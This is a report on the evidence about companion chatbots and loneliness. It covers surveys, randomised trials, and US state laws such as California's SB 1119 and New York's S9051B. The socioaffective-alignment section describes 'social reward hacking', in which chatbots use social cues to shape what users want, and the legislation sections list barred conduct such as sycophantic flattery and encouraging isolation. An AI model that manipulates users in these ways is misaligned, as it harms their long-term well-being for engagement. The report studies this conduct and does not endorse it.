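More Americans agree with the critics than disagree. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 39% thought chatbots mostly hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought they mostly help (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). Another 14% said neither, and 27% weren't sure. Adults under 30 were more negative, with 49% saying hurt and 23% saying help, even though they are more likely to use chatbots for emotional support. Among those aged 65 and over, 40% weren't sure. Asian Americans, whom Pew surveyed only in English, leaned the other way, with 37% saying help and 25% saying hurt.

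In Rainie and Anderson's survey of 1,505 adults, 69% expected AI to weaken bonds between people, including 33% who expected it to weaken them a lot. That question was about AI in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of automated checkouts or lost jobs.

None of this is evidence that chatbots harm lonely people. Only 4% of US adults told Pew that they use chatbots for companionship, so most respondents were judging something they had never tried, often after news coverage of suicides and lawsuits. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) instead polled 496 Americans about their own experience. In that poll, 10% said chatbots had made them less lonely, 5% said lonelier and 45% reported no change. The remaining 40% had never used one. These answers don't prove that chatbots are safe, either. Many of the people who reported no change had presumably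 used them for things like recipes or spreadsheets, and someone who feels less lonely may not notice that they have stopped calling their friends.

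## The case for allowing them under conditions, and the laws that set conditions

People who hold the third position think the effects of a companion chatbot depend on how a company designs it and who uses it. They want governments to regulate harmful designs and protect the users most at risk, without accepting or rejecting the product as a whole. Their argument starts from exceptions that people on both sides make. Kuyda would keep children off companion chatbots despite wanting them widely available, and Bloom, who worries about them, would still give one to a lonely widow of 85.

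The interviews by Pang and colleagues fit this view, since they suggested that the same chatbot helps some people and harms others. Design matters too, because a company can make a chatbot say "I missed you" or stop it from saying so without changing the underlying model. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues argue in *All Too Human?* that human-like AI is often benign but that some human-like features create risks, such as an emotional bond that leads users to give up too much privacy.

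Allowing companion chatbots under conditions works only if regulators can separate what comforts people from what harms them. A lonely man may feel better because the chatbot seems glad to hear from him, and may find it hard to stop using it for the same reason. In that case, a rule that removed the harm would also remove the benefit, and governments would have to choose between allowing the product as it is and banning it.

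### Socioaffective alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want or what is right. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that researchers usually treat people's goals as fixed. That assumption fails for a companion chatbot, because the relationship changes what the user wants. Suppose a shy student starts using a chatbot to practise for dating, and after three months would rather talk to it than go on a date. The chatbot now gives her what she wants, and she rates it highly, so by the usual standard it is well aligned.

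Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI system with a person's goals while accounting for how the two influence each other over time. Kirk and colleagues call the main failure "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well in a way nobody intended, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. In social reward hacking, a chatbot gets longer conversations or better ratings by using social cues to shape what the user wants or believes, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. Training on users' ratings can produce this behavior even if nobody intends it.

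Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas that follow:

- **Present and future.** A chatbot can give users what they want now or challenge them for their later benefit. One option is "friction by design", meaning deliberate obstacles to relying on the AI. A chatbot might ask a user to draft a difficult message to her sister before it offers any help.
- **Influence and autonomy.** If months of conversation have changed someone's preferences, it is hard to tell which of them are still the person's own.
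- **Chatbots and people.** A chatbot can satisfy some of the need to feel connected while making the user less able or willing to deal with other people.

The paper is conceptual and doesn't settle how to make these trade-offs. A chatbot that overrides users' wishes for the sake of their future selves is paternalistic, and somebody at a company has to decide what those future selves need. As a partial answer, Kirk and colleagues suggest helping users notice patterns they would reject on reflection. The chatbot might show the student that she has turned down four invitations this month and let her decide whether she minds.

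### What makes a relationship with an AI appropriate

In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues try to set a minimum standard for relationships between people and AI. They leave people free to decide what relationship they want with an AI, if any, and ask only what would make one inappropriate. They take four values from the ethics of human relationships.

The first is benefit, and there is a case against a relationship whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits. Flourishing concerns longer-term growth, so a companion that cheers someone up every night but never lets them discover they are wrong could benefit them without helping them flourish. Autonomy requires valid consent, which means the user is capable of consenting, is not under pressure and knows the relevant facts. Care means a commitment to meeting the other party's needs.

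A chatbot can't care about anyone, so Manzini and colleagues apply the value of care to its developer. A company that encourages people to rely on a companion and then deletes it has failed to care for them, even if every conversation was harmless. None of the American laws described below requires a company to warn users before it shuts down a companion or changes its personality.

Their recommendations include not designing assistants to create emotional dependence, testing for it, and borrowing from the professional norms of therapists, who are friendly but keep some distance. They also doubt that accepting terms and conditions on the first day amounts to consent to a relationship nobody could foresee. Most of them worked at Google, which sells its own assistant, but their standard would be demanding for Google too.

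### State laws in the United States

Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). California and New York have gone furthest, with two laws each.

| | New York, 2025 | California SB 243, 2025 | California SB 1119, 2026 | New York S9051B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties protect | All users | All users, with extras for known minors | Under-18s | Under-18s |
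| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | If a reasonable person could be misled; every three hours for known minors | Periodically | No schedule, but a ban on posing as human |
| Time limits | None | None | One hour a session, two hours a day, unless a parent changes them | None |
| Age check | None | None | Age signal from the device or app store | Choice of methods; a user's own claim to be an adult isn't enough |
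| Who can sue | Attorney general | Injured users | Public prosecutors and harmed families | Attorney general |
| In force | November 2025 | January 2026 | Mostly July 2027 | January 2027 |

New York's 2025 law requires anyone offering an AI companion to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). WSHU (2025) reported that fines help pay for suicide prevention.

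California's SB 243 also requires a crisis protocol. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not what the company sells it for, so it plausibly covers ChatGPT as well as Replika. The law exempts customer service bots and most video game characters.

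### California's SB 1119

In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harm, such as encouraging self-harm (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025). Newsom feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, which lets companies offer companion chatbots to children but regulates how they do so. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

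The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), contains these main duties:

- **Risk assessment.** Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children, document them and take reasonable steps to reduce them.
- **Default settings.** For under-18s, memory of past conversations and push notifications are off, and the time limits apply. Only a parent can change these settings. Users aged 16 and 17 may continue saved conversations if the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile.
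- **Conduct.** Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest in a child, flattering excessively, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support or discouraging breaks.
- **Crisis response.** When there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the company must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that could endanger the child, or give the child a direct connection to a helpline.
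- **Audits.** An independent auditor must check compliance by January 2029 and every two years after that.
- **Penalties.** Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue for actual harm.

When a chatbot detects a child's threat of self-harm, California law lets the company connect the child to a helpline instead of alerting a parent. The company has to tell a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that the child has seriously self-harmed or died. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported a stricter rule, that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat.

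Two features of the law may weaken it. First, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. The companies that make specialist companion apps are much smaller than OpenAI or Google, so the exemption probably covers most of the products designed to create attachment. Second, California may protect children who use chatbots less in the first half of 2027 than it did in 2026. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's protections for known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement duties do not start until 1 July 2027.

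Newsom signed several related bills. According to CalMatters, they include standards for independent AI auditors and a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16.

### New York's twelve barred features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, apart from narrow tools such as customer service bots that can't discuss anything else. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve features that companies may not provide to under-18s. In plain language, a chatbot may not:

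1. suggest that it is a human or living character, real or fictional, or that it feels human emotions;
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
3. present personal opinions or make emotional appeals;
4. flatter the user or agree with them sycophantically;
5. raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond answering what they asked;
6. use health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago;
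7. deceive minors about being a machine without feelings;
8. simulate companionship in any other way that the attorney general prohibits by regulation;
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse;
10. encourage secrecy or isolation, or discourage the user from seeking help;
11. put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails;
12. produce or facilitate sexually explicit material.

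The last four target conduct that hardly anyone defends. The first eight rule out most of what makes a chatbot a companion, along with some ordinary uses. For example, a 15-year-old couldn't interview a chatbot for a history project if it answered as though it were the living Julius Caesar. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that the law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

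The ban on memory could make a chatbot less safe. If a girl says on Monday that she has been thinking about killing herself, the ban would stop the chatbot from using that information on Tuesday, when she asks how many painkillers are in a packet. California's limit on memory has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe. New York's has no such exception, although its attorney general can write detailed rules.

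Companies can still offer these features to adults, but only after checking their age, so a New Yorker who wants an AI girlfriend will have to show that he is an adult. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

### Federal, European and Chinese rules

Congress has done little to regulate AI, as Levy noted, and President Trump has warned states against regulating it. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry in September 2025 into how large technology companies protect children who use chatbots, The Record reported.

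The European Union has no law specifically about companion chatbots, but parts of its AI Act apply to them. Since February 2025 the act has banned AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 companies have also had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Italy acted earlier under privacy law. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app lacked age checks, according to Manzini and colleagues.

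China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft called for companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, have a human operator take over when a user explicitly talks of suicide, and get a guardian's consent before a minor uses such a service for emotional companionship. It would also have required companies to watch for signs of dependence in users of any age and to intervene.

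American legislators have done little about that last problem. Adults in California and New York get little beyond notices and crisis referrals. The third position holds that the effects depend on the user, but these laws distinguish users almost entirely by age. A recently bereaved man of 70 gets no more protection than anyone else over 18. This is close to what Kuyda wanted, with adults free to choose and children protected, though she would have preferred the industry to write the rules.

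Character.AI went further than the law required when it ended open-ended chats for under-18s in late 2025. Other companies may follow, because a company that excludes children from its chatbot avoids most of SB 1119's duties.

### Do the measures work?

A reminder that the chatbot is a machine can correct users who believe otherwise, but most users of companion apps already know. Kirk and colleagues retell Weizenbaum's story of his secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA for months and still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. A label can still change how a conversation feels, as the study of AI-written empathy cited by Zohar and colleagues suggests. That might loosen an unhealthy attachment, but it might also hurt someone in despair who reads that nobody is there. A company could test this by randomly varying the reminders and measuring both use and distress.

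The three-hour interval is also so long that someone who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every night would never reach it.

**Time limits.** The best evidence for limits is indirect. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, a two-week break had some benefit, but the participants were adults who gave up AI assistants altogether, not teenagers who cut their use from three hours a day to two. California's daily limit applies separately to each company, so a child could spend two hours on ChatGPT, two on Gemini and two on a companion app. The hourly session limit has no stated exception for a child in crisis.

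A crisis referral helps only if the software detects the danger, the user contacts the service, and the service helps. From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report how many referrals they issue each year. That number can't show whether anyone contacted the service, and it could rise because more users are in distress or because detection has improved.

Alerting parents risks false alarms. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are in imminent danger. Software that catches 90% of those in danger and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about one in twelve would be correct. Showing a teenager a helpline number unnecessarily does little harm, but an alert to a parent could reveal that the teenager is gay or make them stop confiding in anyone. This is a good reason for California's law to allow a choice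 between alerting a parent and giving a helpline number, even though the choice makes the law sound weaker.

California checks users' ages with an age bracket sent by the device or app store. According to The Record, the system doesn't require photo ID, and companies aren't liable for mistakes if they make an effort to comply. Not requiring ID protects privacy, but a child using a parent's tablet may be treated as an adult. New York's approach should be harder to evade because users can't simply declare that they are over 18. In both states, a child who gets past the check receives the adult product without any of the protections for minors. Most of these checks are too new for anyone to know how often this happens, but companies could estimate it by auditing a sample of accounts.

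### Objections

*Age checks threaten privacy.* People tell companion chatbots things they tell nobody else, and may not want a company to be able to connect those conversations to a passport. New York requires companies to offer an age check that either doesn't rely on government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the information afterward. This answers much of the objection, provided companies do delete it. Crisis protocols are harder to reconcile with privacy, because software has to scan conversations to detect danger. SB 1119 also requires companies to keep records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. Those records could help a grieving family find out what happened, but a teenager who recovers might want them deleted.

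*The laws restrict speech.* In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, because games are protected speech. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check users' ages. New York's ban on sexual material is therefore probably safer from legal challenge than its bans on opinions and flattery. Defenders can answer that the state is regulating how a product behaves, much as it regulates toys, and that a chatbot has no opinions to suppress. But users have an interest in what they may read and hear, whoever or whatever wrote it. Under both 2026 laws, if a court strikes down one provision, the others survive.

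*The rules cover too much.* The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the New York bill would cover tutoring programs, language-learning apps and accessibility tools. The final law exempts research and technical tools only if they can't discuss other topics, so it would still cover a good tutoring program that can also talk about a pupil's exam nerves. In California, the Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 while it was before the Assembly (California Legislature, 2026), but OpenAI supported the law.

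*Some teenagers will lose support they need.* *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Under New York's law, a chatbot can still respond to a teenager who says she is miserable and refer her to somebody who can help, but it can't act as her friend or remember the conversation the next day. Supporters of the law think this is right because a teenager in trouble needs an adult. That argument is weaker when her parents are the cause of the trouble. It also depends on teenagers turning to people when they lose a companion, and some may instead turn to an app whose operator ignores the law.

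### Where the three positions part

The disagreement comes down to a few questions of fact:

- Does talking to a chatbot relieve loneliness, and for how long?
- Does ordinary use turn into dependence, and how often?
- Do chatbots take time away from friends and family, or mostly fill time that people would have spent alone?
- Which users benefit and which are harmed, and can anyone tell them apart in advance?
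- How often do chatbots contribute to suicide, delusion or other grave harm, and how much of it can safeguards prevent?
- Do companies make more money from features that harm users, and can they remove those features without losing the benefits?

It also depends on moral questions that better data won't settle:

- Is something missing from a friendship with a machine that can't care, even if the user is happy with it?
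- When may a government restrict what adults choose for themselves?
- How much comfort for many people would justify a serious risk to a few?

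## Whether talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness: experiments of days and weeks

The case for companion chatbots depends on whether a lonely person is better off talking to a chatbot than to nobody. Four teams have run relevant randomised trials. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 2024) measured loneliness minutes after a conversation. Li, Folk and colleagues (*Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, 2026) measured it after two weeks. Guingrich and Graziano (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025) compared using Replika with playing word games. Fang, Liu and colleagues (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025) compared nine ways of using ChatGPT.

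| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 227 analysed | 15 minutes | Another participant, YouTube, doing nothing | Fell by about 7 points out of 100, as it did with a person |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily sessions | 676 who finished | 7 days | Answering the loneliness questions only | Lower after each chat, but no build-up |
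| Li and colleagues | 296 | 14 days | Texting a fellow student, writing a sentence a day | Fell with a fellow student, but not with the chatbot |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |

The results look contradictory mainly because the teams measured loneliness at different moments and gave their comparison groups different things to do.

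### Minutes after a conversation

De Freitas and colleagues recruited people online and assigned them to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube, or sitting alone without a device. Participants rated how lonely they felt at that moment just before and after, using the three-question UCLA loneliness scale, scored out of 100.

Loneliness scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among people who talked to Jessie and from 38.4 to 31.3 among people who talked to another participant. Each drop is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual convention. Scores rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among people who sat alone.

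The researchers told another group that Jessie was a person. Only 37% of them believed it, and their loneliness fell by about 10 points. People who knew they were talking to a machine also became less lonely, by 7 points, so people evidently don't have to be fooled to feel better. The difference between the two drops isn't reliable, since the 10-point figure comes from just 32 people.

The finding that Jessie did as well as a person is uncertain because it rests on a comparison of 54 people with 46. The data are compatible with a person being anywhere from about 7 points better than the chatbot to about 6 points worse, according to a calculation from the averages and test statistics in the paper. The chatbot's advantage over YouTube is also too small to be sure of in this experiment alone. De Freitas and colleagues excluded about half of their recruits for failing a question about the instructions,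 but got similar results when they included them.

The person was also a stranger whom the participant would never meet again, so the result does not show that a chatbot is as good as a friend.

### Feeling heard

A later experiment tested which features of a chatbot matter. De Freitas and colleagues gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots for 15 minutes, all running on GPT-4. The first, Jessie, had instructions to be caring and friendly. The second, a general assistant, had instructions to be formal and concise and to offer no emotional responses. The third would help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units.

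Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and by 2.1 with the formal assistant, but didn't change significantly with the third chatbot. Participants also rated how much they felt heard, meaning that the chatbot seemed to understand them and respond with empathy and respect. Jessie scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the third chatbot 12.

The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between groups an intermediate factor explains. In the comparison between Jessie and the formal assistant, feeling heard explained more than twice as much of the difference as how competent the chatbot seemed. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but could not randomly assign how heard they felt. Someone who already feels less lonely may rate the chatbot more kindly for that reason.

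The evidence for the effect of the instructions themselves is much stronger, and it supports allowing companion chatbots under conditions. A few paragraphs of instructions, given to the same model, raised the relief from hardly any to a useful amount. But critics expect the caring manner that produced this relief to create attachment too, so the experiment doesn't show that a company could remove the harm and keep the relief.

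All these experiments asked people how lonely they were, gave them a friendly chatbot and then asked again, which makes the purpose fairly obvious. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran a version with 713 people that asked about loneliness only afterwards. People who had talked to Jessie had an average loneliness score of 25.6, compared with 36.9 for people who had used the chatbot that only did grammar and sums, a difference of 0.4 SD. Fifteen minutes with the grammar and sums chatbot might have irritated people enough to exaggerate the gap, but in the earlier experiment it barely changed their loneliness.

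*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version of the paper published in the Journal of Consumer Research, adds that neither distraction nor talking about oneself is enough to explain the effect, so something about the replies seems to matter.

### What is left the next day

To see whether the relief would last, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to Jessie for 15 minutes every day for a week. The chatbot could now remember earlier conversations. A comparison group answered the loneliness questions once a day without talking to the chatbot.

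Loneliness fell after a chat with Jessie on all seven days, from an average of 36.6 to 30.7. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on the other six, so people didn't seem to tire of the chatbot within a week. Scores after a chat were about 5 points lower than the comparison group's, though the gap was not statistically significant on three of the seven days.

The scores before each chat show no sign that the relief lasted until the next day. If it had, people in the chatbot group would have started each session less lonely than people who had no chatbot. The comparison group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth, compared with 36.6 for the chatbot group before chatting. Loneliness fell during the week in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day with the chatbot and 1.4 without it. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that daily questions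 about loneliness may have felt like somebody checking in.

De Freitas, the study's lead author, now also describes the relief as acute and not durable. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), he writes that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions".

Two features of the week-long trial may have exaggerated the chatbot's benefit. The chatbot group spent about 20 minutes a day on the study and the comparison group less than two, so any pleasant activity might have produced some of the difference. Also, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the comparison group. If those who left were the ones who found Jessie tedious, the results for those who stayed would overstate the benefit. However, the researchers repeated the analysis with the dropouts included and got similar results.

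On this evidence, a chatbot is closer to the painkiller in Zohar and colleagues' comparison than to the meal, but temporary relief can be worth having. Its value depends partly on how long it lasts, which De Freitas and colleagues can only place between a few minutes and a day. An hour might be enough for the Replika users who, according to Kuyda, have one long session before going to sleep. Researchers could measure how long the relief lasts by messaging participants at random times in the evening and asking how they feel.

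### Two weeks with a fellow student

Li and colleagues recruited 296 first-semester students at a Canadian university, choosing them because they were likely to be short of company. They assigned each student to one of three daily tasks on Discord, a messaging app, for two weeks. One group texted another first-year student picked at random. The second texted Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen actively, validate feelings and care about how the student was doing. The third wrote a single sentence about their day.

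Students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and again on day 15. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% both among those who texted Sam and among those who wrote a sentence. At those rates, a starting score of 40 would fall to about 36 for a student who texted a peer and 39 for a student in either of the other two groups.

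UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reported that students were in a less negative mood after talking to the chatbot Sam than after writing in the journal. But their better mood each day did not lead to less loneliness at the end of the fortnight.

That is very close to what De Freitas and colleagues found. In both trials people felt better just after talking to a chatbot, but later they were about as lonely as people who had done almost nothing. Suppose a student's loneliness is 40 every evening at eight o'clock, drops to 34 after a chat, and is back at 40 by the following evening. A researcher who asks at a quarter past eight will conclude that the chatbot works, but one who asks on the morning of day 15 will conclude that it doesn't, because the first is measuring immediate relief and the second is measuring lasting change.

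The human comparison also differed. In 15 minutes, a stranger can offer attention and some conversation, much as a chatbot can. After two weeks of daily texts, the stranger has become an acquaintance who attends the same university and might suggest a study group. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students in the peer group exchanged contact details at the end. Participants could also keep using their Discord chats for another week, and Metko reports that the share who did so was more than twice as high with a peer as with the chatbot.

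### Why the peer did better

The chatbot, Sam, did worse than the human partners, even though Li and colleagues' analysis of the messages found that it expressed more empathy than they did. But students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards another student. Li thinks this may explain the result, because people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter.

This explanation is plausible and resembles Routledge's point about mattering to others, but the trial didn't test it. The peers differed from Sam in many ways. They had lives of their own, they could meet the student for lunch, and they had chosen to reply, at least as far as anyone in a paid or supervised study does. To isolate the explanation, an experiment might pair students with real people but let only one person in each pair ask for help.

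The psychologist Nicholas Epley, quoted in Fortune (2026), offered another explanation, which is that a conversation with a chatbot doesn't give people "that sense of being known by another person". De Freitas's participants did feel heard, but feeling heard for 15 minutes may be different from believing that somebody knows you and will remember you.

The questionnaire may also have affected the result. The full UCLA scale includes statements such as "There is no one I can turn to" and "No one really knows me well." Two weeks of texting a classmate gives a student a new reason to disagree with these statements, but a student who texted Sam may not count Sam as anyone, however pleasant the conversations were. This makes it harder for a chatbot to achieve a lasting effect on this scale than on a question about how someone feels right now, though that isn't really a flaw in the scale, since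 loneliness is about human connection.

De Freitas raises two reasonable objections to the trial. The paired students met briefly in person before they started texting, which may have given them a head start, and it isn't clear that Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting could explain some of the gap between the peer and the chatbot, but not why two weeks with the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day. Poor memory might explain that result. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model much less capable than those companies offer now, and the other trials used models that are similarly out of date.

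A longer trial did find a lasting benefit. De Freitas describes a six-week study he co-authored with Cachia and colleagues, in which students with a wellness-oriented AI companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who weren't assigned the app. But the comparison group got no intervention, whereas Li's got a small daily task and a daily survey, and attention from researchers can by itself make people feel better. An app designed around wellness may also do things that an ordinary companion doesn't. The result is a good reason to keep testing, but it doesn't invalidate Li's.

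For the argument about wide deployment, what the chatbot is compared with matters more than any of these details. If the realistic alternative to a chatbot is nobody, the peer group doesn't matter, and the relevant finding is that Sam improved students' moods but not their loneliness. That supports only a modest version of the claim that a chatbot is better than nothing.

The peer group casts doubt on a different premise, that nobody can supply human company on demand. Li and colleagues supplied it by introducing first-year students to each other. They didn't need volunteers or trained listeners, since both people in each pair stood to benefit. A university could do the same for very little money. Sometimes people lack company just because nobody has introduced them to each other, though introductions would be harder to arrange for people who are housebound or live far from anyone in a similar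 position.

### Three weeks with Replika

The trials described so far used chatbots the researchers had built. Guingrich and Graziano used Replika, a commercial chatbot. They recruited 183 people online and assigned them to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing New York Times word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof and did the assigned activity an average of 6.6 days a week. About 85% finished the trial.

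At the end there was no significant difference between Replika and word games in loneliness, in a broader measure of social health, or in how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. Word games are a demanding comparison in that they are also absorbing and enjoyable. But they involve no company, so if Replika relieved loneliness in any lasting way, it should have done better than Wordle.

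The trial could easily have missed a small effect. With about 78 people in each group, a single comparison between them would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is larger than most of the momentary effects that De Freitas and colleagues found. The researchers also asked participants, for security, not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying, which probably ruled out the conversations in which a companion is most useful.

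The groups did differ in how much they said they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". After one week the Replika group averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale and the word-game group 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks but no longer significant by day 21. If Replika had dulled the wish for company, as Bloom's argument that chatbots silence a useful signal suggests, its users should have scored lower than the word-game group. However, the questions don't specify *human* company. Some people may have meant that they wanted to talk to Replika, in which case using the chatbot had made them want to use it more.

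### Seeing the chatbot as human

Guingrich and Graziano argue that the overall result hides a pattern involving anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human feelings, intentions or consciousness to a machine. For example, they asked participants whether Replika could feel pain or love, and whether it was aware of them.

People who began the study wanting company more tended to see Replika as more human, with a correlation of 0.40. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Those who saw it as more human tended to report that it had affected their social lives more, with a correlation of 0.52. The effects they reported were mostly good. In a mediation analysis, seeing Replika as human accounted for a little over half of the link between wanting company and reporting a social effect. How lonely people were at the start didn't predict how human Replika seemed to them.

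The pattern rests on people's own judgement of what Replika had done for them. People who anthropomorphised Replika scored no differently from those who didn't on a separate scale of social health, whose questions cover friendships and belonging without mentioning the chatbot. Those who anthropomorphised it may have felt that their relationships had improved when little had changed.

Participants who attributed human qualities to the word games also reported more effect on their social lives, with a correlation of 0.33. Since playing Wordle is unlikely to have changed many friendships, part of the relationship probably reflects a habit of giving high answers to survey questions, or general enthusiasm for whatever one has been assigned. The link was stronger for Replika, so this can't be the whole explanation, but the study didn't randomly assign people to see the chatbot as human. A trial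 could do so by giving some participants a companion that talks about its feelings and others one that doesn't.

Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had kept using Replika or playing the games, and 65 people in each group replied. In the Replika group, 22% had used the app again, and six people were still using it. In the games group, 62% had gone on playing, and 26 people were still doing so. This is evidence against the idea that everyone who tries a companion app gets hooked. It is weaker evidence about people who seek one out, because nobody in the trial had done that and most evidently didn't miss the app.

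### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a kind of topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked).

None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on the outcomes. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, was more positive about some of the conditions. 404 Media quotes that version's finding that some forms of use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness". The revised version doesn't support a firm conclusion that voice is better than text, or that talking about personal matters is better or worse than talking about impersonal ones.

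This result is mildly discouraging for people who hope to make companion chatbots safe through design. An engaging voice, which one might expect to matter, didn't detectably help or hurt over four weeks. But five minutes a day is a small dose, and the trial didn't vary the behaviors that worry legislators in California and New York, such as flattery or claims to be conscious.

Participants could talk for longer than five minutes, and those who did were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and showed more signs of dependence on the chatbot. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't decide how long anyone talked, though press coverage often treats it as the trial's main result. Guingrich and Graziano also point out that the associations were very small, and that the large sample made them detectable.

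Across all nine conditions, loneliness fell slightly during the month. That can't be credited to ChatGPT either, since there was no group without a chatbot. The fall might equally have come from the time of year or from people getting bored with the questionnaire. In De Freitas's week-long trial, loneliness also fell in the comparison group, who did nothing except answer questions.

Zhao and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by testing a two-week break from AI assistants, which slightly reduced loneliness. Their participants had been using assistants for all sorts of purposes, so the result doesn't contradict the momentary relief that De Freitas and colleagues found. But it suggests that ordinary use wasn't protecting Zhao's participants from loneliness.

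### People who are severely lonely

These trials largely leave out the people for whom supporters make the strongest case. Petrova notes that most of the students in Li's trial were not very lonely to begin with. About six in ten of Guingrich and Graziano's participants were married, dating or living with a partner. De Freitas and colleagues recruited adults who do paid surveys online. When they asked 42 such people how they used technology to cope with loneliness, nobody mentioned an AI companion. None of the trials set out to recruit housebound people or people with dementia.

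Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of Li's study, told UBC that students have many chances to meet people, and that companion chatbots might be valuable for more isolated groups such as the elderly. A chatbot adds little for a student who has classmates to turn to. It could add a lot for a widow of 85 who has nobody else, or it could fail to help her because it can't provide what she lacks.

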